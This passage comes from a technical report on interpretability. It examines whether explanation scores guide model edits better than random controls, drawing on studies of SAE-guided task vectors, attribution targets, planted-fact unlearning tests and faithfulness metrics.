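Dream also gives a good reason not to draw the opposite conclusion, that an explanation must be false if random scores work just as well. Hase and colleagues, who do not claim that tracing is wrong, suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit in another layer can then override what the model has stored, before or after the information reaches the original layer. The explanation would be correct about where the fact is stored, even though the edit succeeded elsewhere.

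More than one selection can also work. In the refusal experiments by Eswar and colleagues, two scoring methods picked almost entirely different rows, and both selections made the models refuse. If a random selection also happens to work, its tie with the real one shows only that the real one wasn't the only selection that could.

A powerful editor makes a tie between the real scores and the control more likely, because it can succeed almost anywhere. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, editing the probed heads worked better than editing random heads when the edit was crude, but the two tied when the edit was optimised by training. In the unlearning experiments by Habbati and colleagues, the gradient had already concentrated the change in the late layers, regardless of the mask. One way to check for this is to weaken the editor, by taking fewer steps or changing fewer items, and see whether the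 real scores then outperform the control. If they do, they contain useful information that the stronger editor could succeed without.

A correct explanation can also go out of date during the edit. Its scores describe the model before the change, but a long optimisation may change which components matter. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), gradient-based methods are better than others at identifying the components that will matter after an update, even when the update does not use gradient descent. When an explanation guides the edit only as well as random scores do, the reason might therefore be that it was accurate for the original model but not for the edited one.

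Finally, the experiment may be unable to detect a difference. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six ways in which a measurement can fail and still return a plausible number. In one, random directions that match the statistics of the real activations become so similar to the real direction that every direction looks typical. In another, the outcome is already at its ceiling, and the sign of the measured effect becomes erratic. The paper recommends positive controls, which are cases with a known effect that the measurement must detect before anyone trusts a null result. In the running example, one could write the scores by hand, with all the weight on the subject, and run the edit on prompts where this ought to help. If even these scores tie with random ones, the test cannot distinguish good scores from bad, so a tie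 between the real scores and random ones is not evidence that the real scores are bad.

### Guidance that helps in one place and fails in another

An explanation can be useful for one decision and useless for another. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, tried to improve the mathematical ability of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model. They fine-tuned a copy on 3,865 number theory problems, then subtracted the original weights from the new ones. This gave them a task vector, a change to the weights that they could add to any set of layers at any strength.

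Lei and colleagues then used an SAE as the explanation. They scored each layer by dividing every feature's average activation on number theory by its average on other subjects and taking the highest ratio. They added the task vector only to the 14 of 34 layers that scored at least 4. In a second version, they used the SAE again to filter the task vector, keeping only the part that lies along the number-theory features.

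| Edit | Number theory | Algebra | Subjects with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 61.3% | – |
| Whole task vector, all layers | 30.0% | 58.1% | 0 of 7 |
| Whole task vector, 14 layers | 39.4% | 67.0% | 5 of 7 |
| Filtered task vector, same selection method | 33.9% | 62.1% | 0 of 7 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that SAEs are good for choosing where to edit a model but bad for choosing what the edit should be. They say SAEs fail at the second task because their features describe directions in the activations, while the task vector is a change to the weights.

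But the edits also differ greatly in size. Filtering left only 2% to 3.5% of the task vector's length, and the best filtered edit added this remainder at a strength of 0.7. That edit still gained 4.3 points on number theory, compared with 9.8 for the whole vector. The difference between the two edits is not significant on that subject either (p is about 0.06 by the test Lei and colleagues use), although it is on algebra. A size-matched control would scale the filtered vector up to the length of the whole one. A larger SAE kept slightly more of the vector and did worse, which is weak evidence that size is not the full explanation.

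The evidence for the layer scores is also weaker than it looks. There was no comparison with random sets of 14 layers, and adding the vector to fewer layers might help regardless of which layers are used. The results for other selections are mixed. In the table, z is the gain on number theory in standard errors, and values above 1.96 count as significant.

| Layers edited | Number of layers | z |
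|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 4 | 14 | 3.41 |
| The same without layers 30–32 | 11 | 3.22 |
| Layers 17–27, chosen by hand | 11 | 2.59 |
| Score of at least 3.5 | 17 | 2.33 |
| Score of at least 4.5 | 11 | 0.73 |

The 11 highest-scoring layers did worse than 11 neighbouring layers from the middle of the network, chosen without scores. Raising the threshold from 4 to 4.5 removes the three lowest-scoring layers of the original 14, and almost all of the gain disappears. Removing layers 30 to 32 instead, which include the highest-scoring layer, has little effect. The scores may separate useful layers from useless ones at a threshold of 4, as Lei and colleagues believe, but they do not rank the useful ones. Because more than 30 configurations were tried, some of the threshold's success could also be due to luck.

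### Fixing the question first

Hase and colleagues explain their result by saying that tracing and editing address different questions, namely where the model carries information about a fact and where a change would best alter its output about that fact. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, extends this argument to saliency scores in general. He argues that a score has no fixed meaning until one has specified five things: the quantity it explains (such as a logit or a probability), what stays fixed, which output is the target, how the model generates text, and which features may receive a score.

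The choice of which quantity to explain changes the result even when the model, prompt and attribution method stay the same. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a language model's answers to 120 factual questions. The prompt-token rankings obtained by explaining a token's logit and its log-probability had a correlation of only 0.57. The contrastive scores in this report avoid that ambiguity because the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

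These controls do not settle which tokens should be allowed to receive a score. When a model has already written part of its answer, its own words are also inputs for the next token. In Nguyen's experiment, these words received 29% of the total attribution and the user's question 25%. In his example, a model is translating "The dog is black" and has written "Le chien est". Most of the attribution for "noir" goes to the French words, which help to predict an adjective, but the word that accounts for its meaning is "black". Concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. When he allowed only prompt tokens to receive a score, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. An explanation-guided edit to an error in the middle of a long answer would therefore act at quite different positions depending on whether the answer's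 own tokens can receive a score.

Faithfulness tests also depend on the question. Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores and checked how quickly the target's logit fell. The real order beat random orders for 91% of targets. When he started with no tokens and added them, it beat random orders for 78%. These results are evidence that the scores correctly identify which tokens, including those the model generated, support the next one, but they don't show which part of the prompt is responsible or where an edit should go. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly treats explanations in general as simplified substitutes for the model that one can judge only against a stated causal question and a measure of error.

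### Models with a known cause

Testing whether an explanation is faithful is easier with a model where the right answer is known in advance. Another explanation method cannot supply that answer, because comparing the two only shows whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore planted facts in weights they had selected beforehand. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights in a language model. During further training, texts about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary texts could change all the weights.

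They then used existing unlearning methods to remove the email addresses of three groups and measured whether each method had changed the right weights. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a weight from the planted set shows more sign of the edit than a weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. SimNPO, the best of the existing methods, removed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the planted weights, but its AUC was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the informed method. SimNPO's outputs therefore indicated success even though it had hardly targeted the weights that held the information.

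The difference became visible when Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the models on other people's data and checked how many of the 100 forgotten addresses came back. The informed method leaked the fewest, which suggests that choosing the right weights makes an edit more durable. For phone numbers and driving licences, however, SimNPO did equally well. The informed method also used a different training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of weights. Running the same objective on a random set with the same number of parameters would isolate it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) includes controls of this kind.

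A model with a cause planted for a test may be easier or harder to explain than an ordinary one. For example, the test might plant a fact in randomly scattered single weights, which is presumably not how ordinary models store facts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that results on models with planted behaviour depend strongly on how the behaviour was planted. A method should therefore succeed on several kinds of planted cause before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

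Planting a known cause in a model can also test faithfulness metrics themselves. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit a model in two ways so that both versions give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one version should say no because it was edited to treat Berlin as the capital, and the other because it was edited to treat London as the capital. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first version but not the second, so a good faithfulness metric should score it higher for the first. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs that a metric scores correctly its causal diagnosticity.

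None of the seven tested metrics for written explanations was significantly better than the random baseline of 0.50 in all eight combinations of four tasks and two models. The most reliable metric, which rewords the model's reasoning and measures how little its answer changes, scored above 0.50 in all eight, but only five of those results were significant. Another, which replaces the reasoning with dots and measures how far the answer changes, scored 0.824 with one model and 0.280 with the other on the same fact-checking task. Some of the very low results are misleading because ties count as failures. Metrics with only yes-or-no outputs produce many ties, so their results, often below 0.02, do not mean that they rate unfaithful explanations higher. The method also depends on the edits working. In the main experiments, the edits were statements in the prompt, not changes to the weights, and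 they seem to have failed on one of the four tasks, where the models gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other in fewer than half of the pairs.

The same design would work for saliency scores, with one model trained to match the verb to the subject and another to match it to the nearest noun. After "The keys to the cabinets", both would predict "are", but faithful scores should point to "keys" in the first model and to "cabinets" in the second.

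The second model is also a case where unfaithful scores would produce a better edit than faithful ones. After "The keys to the cabinet", it writes "is" because of "cabinet", so faithful scores put their weight on that word. But, as in the running example, an edit through "keys" also corrects the verb, and it interferes less with "The key to the cabinet" than an edit through "cabinet" does.
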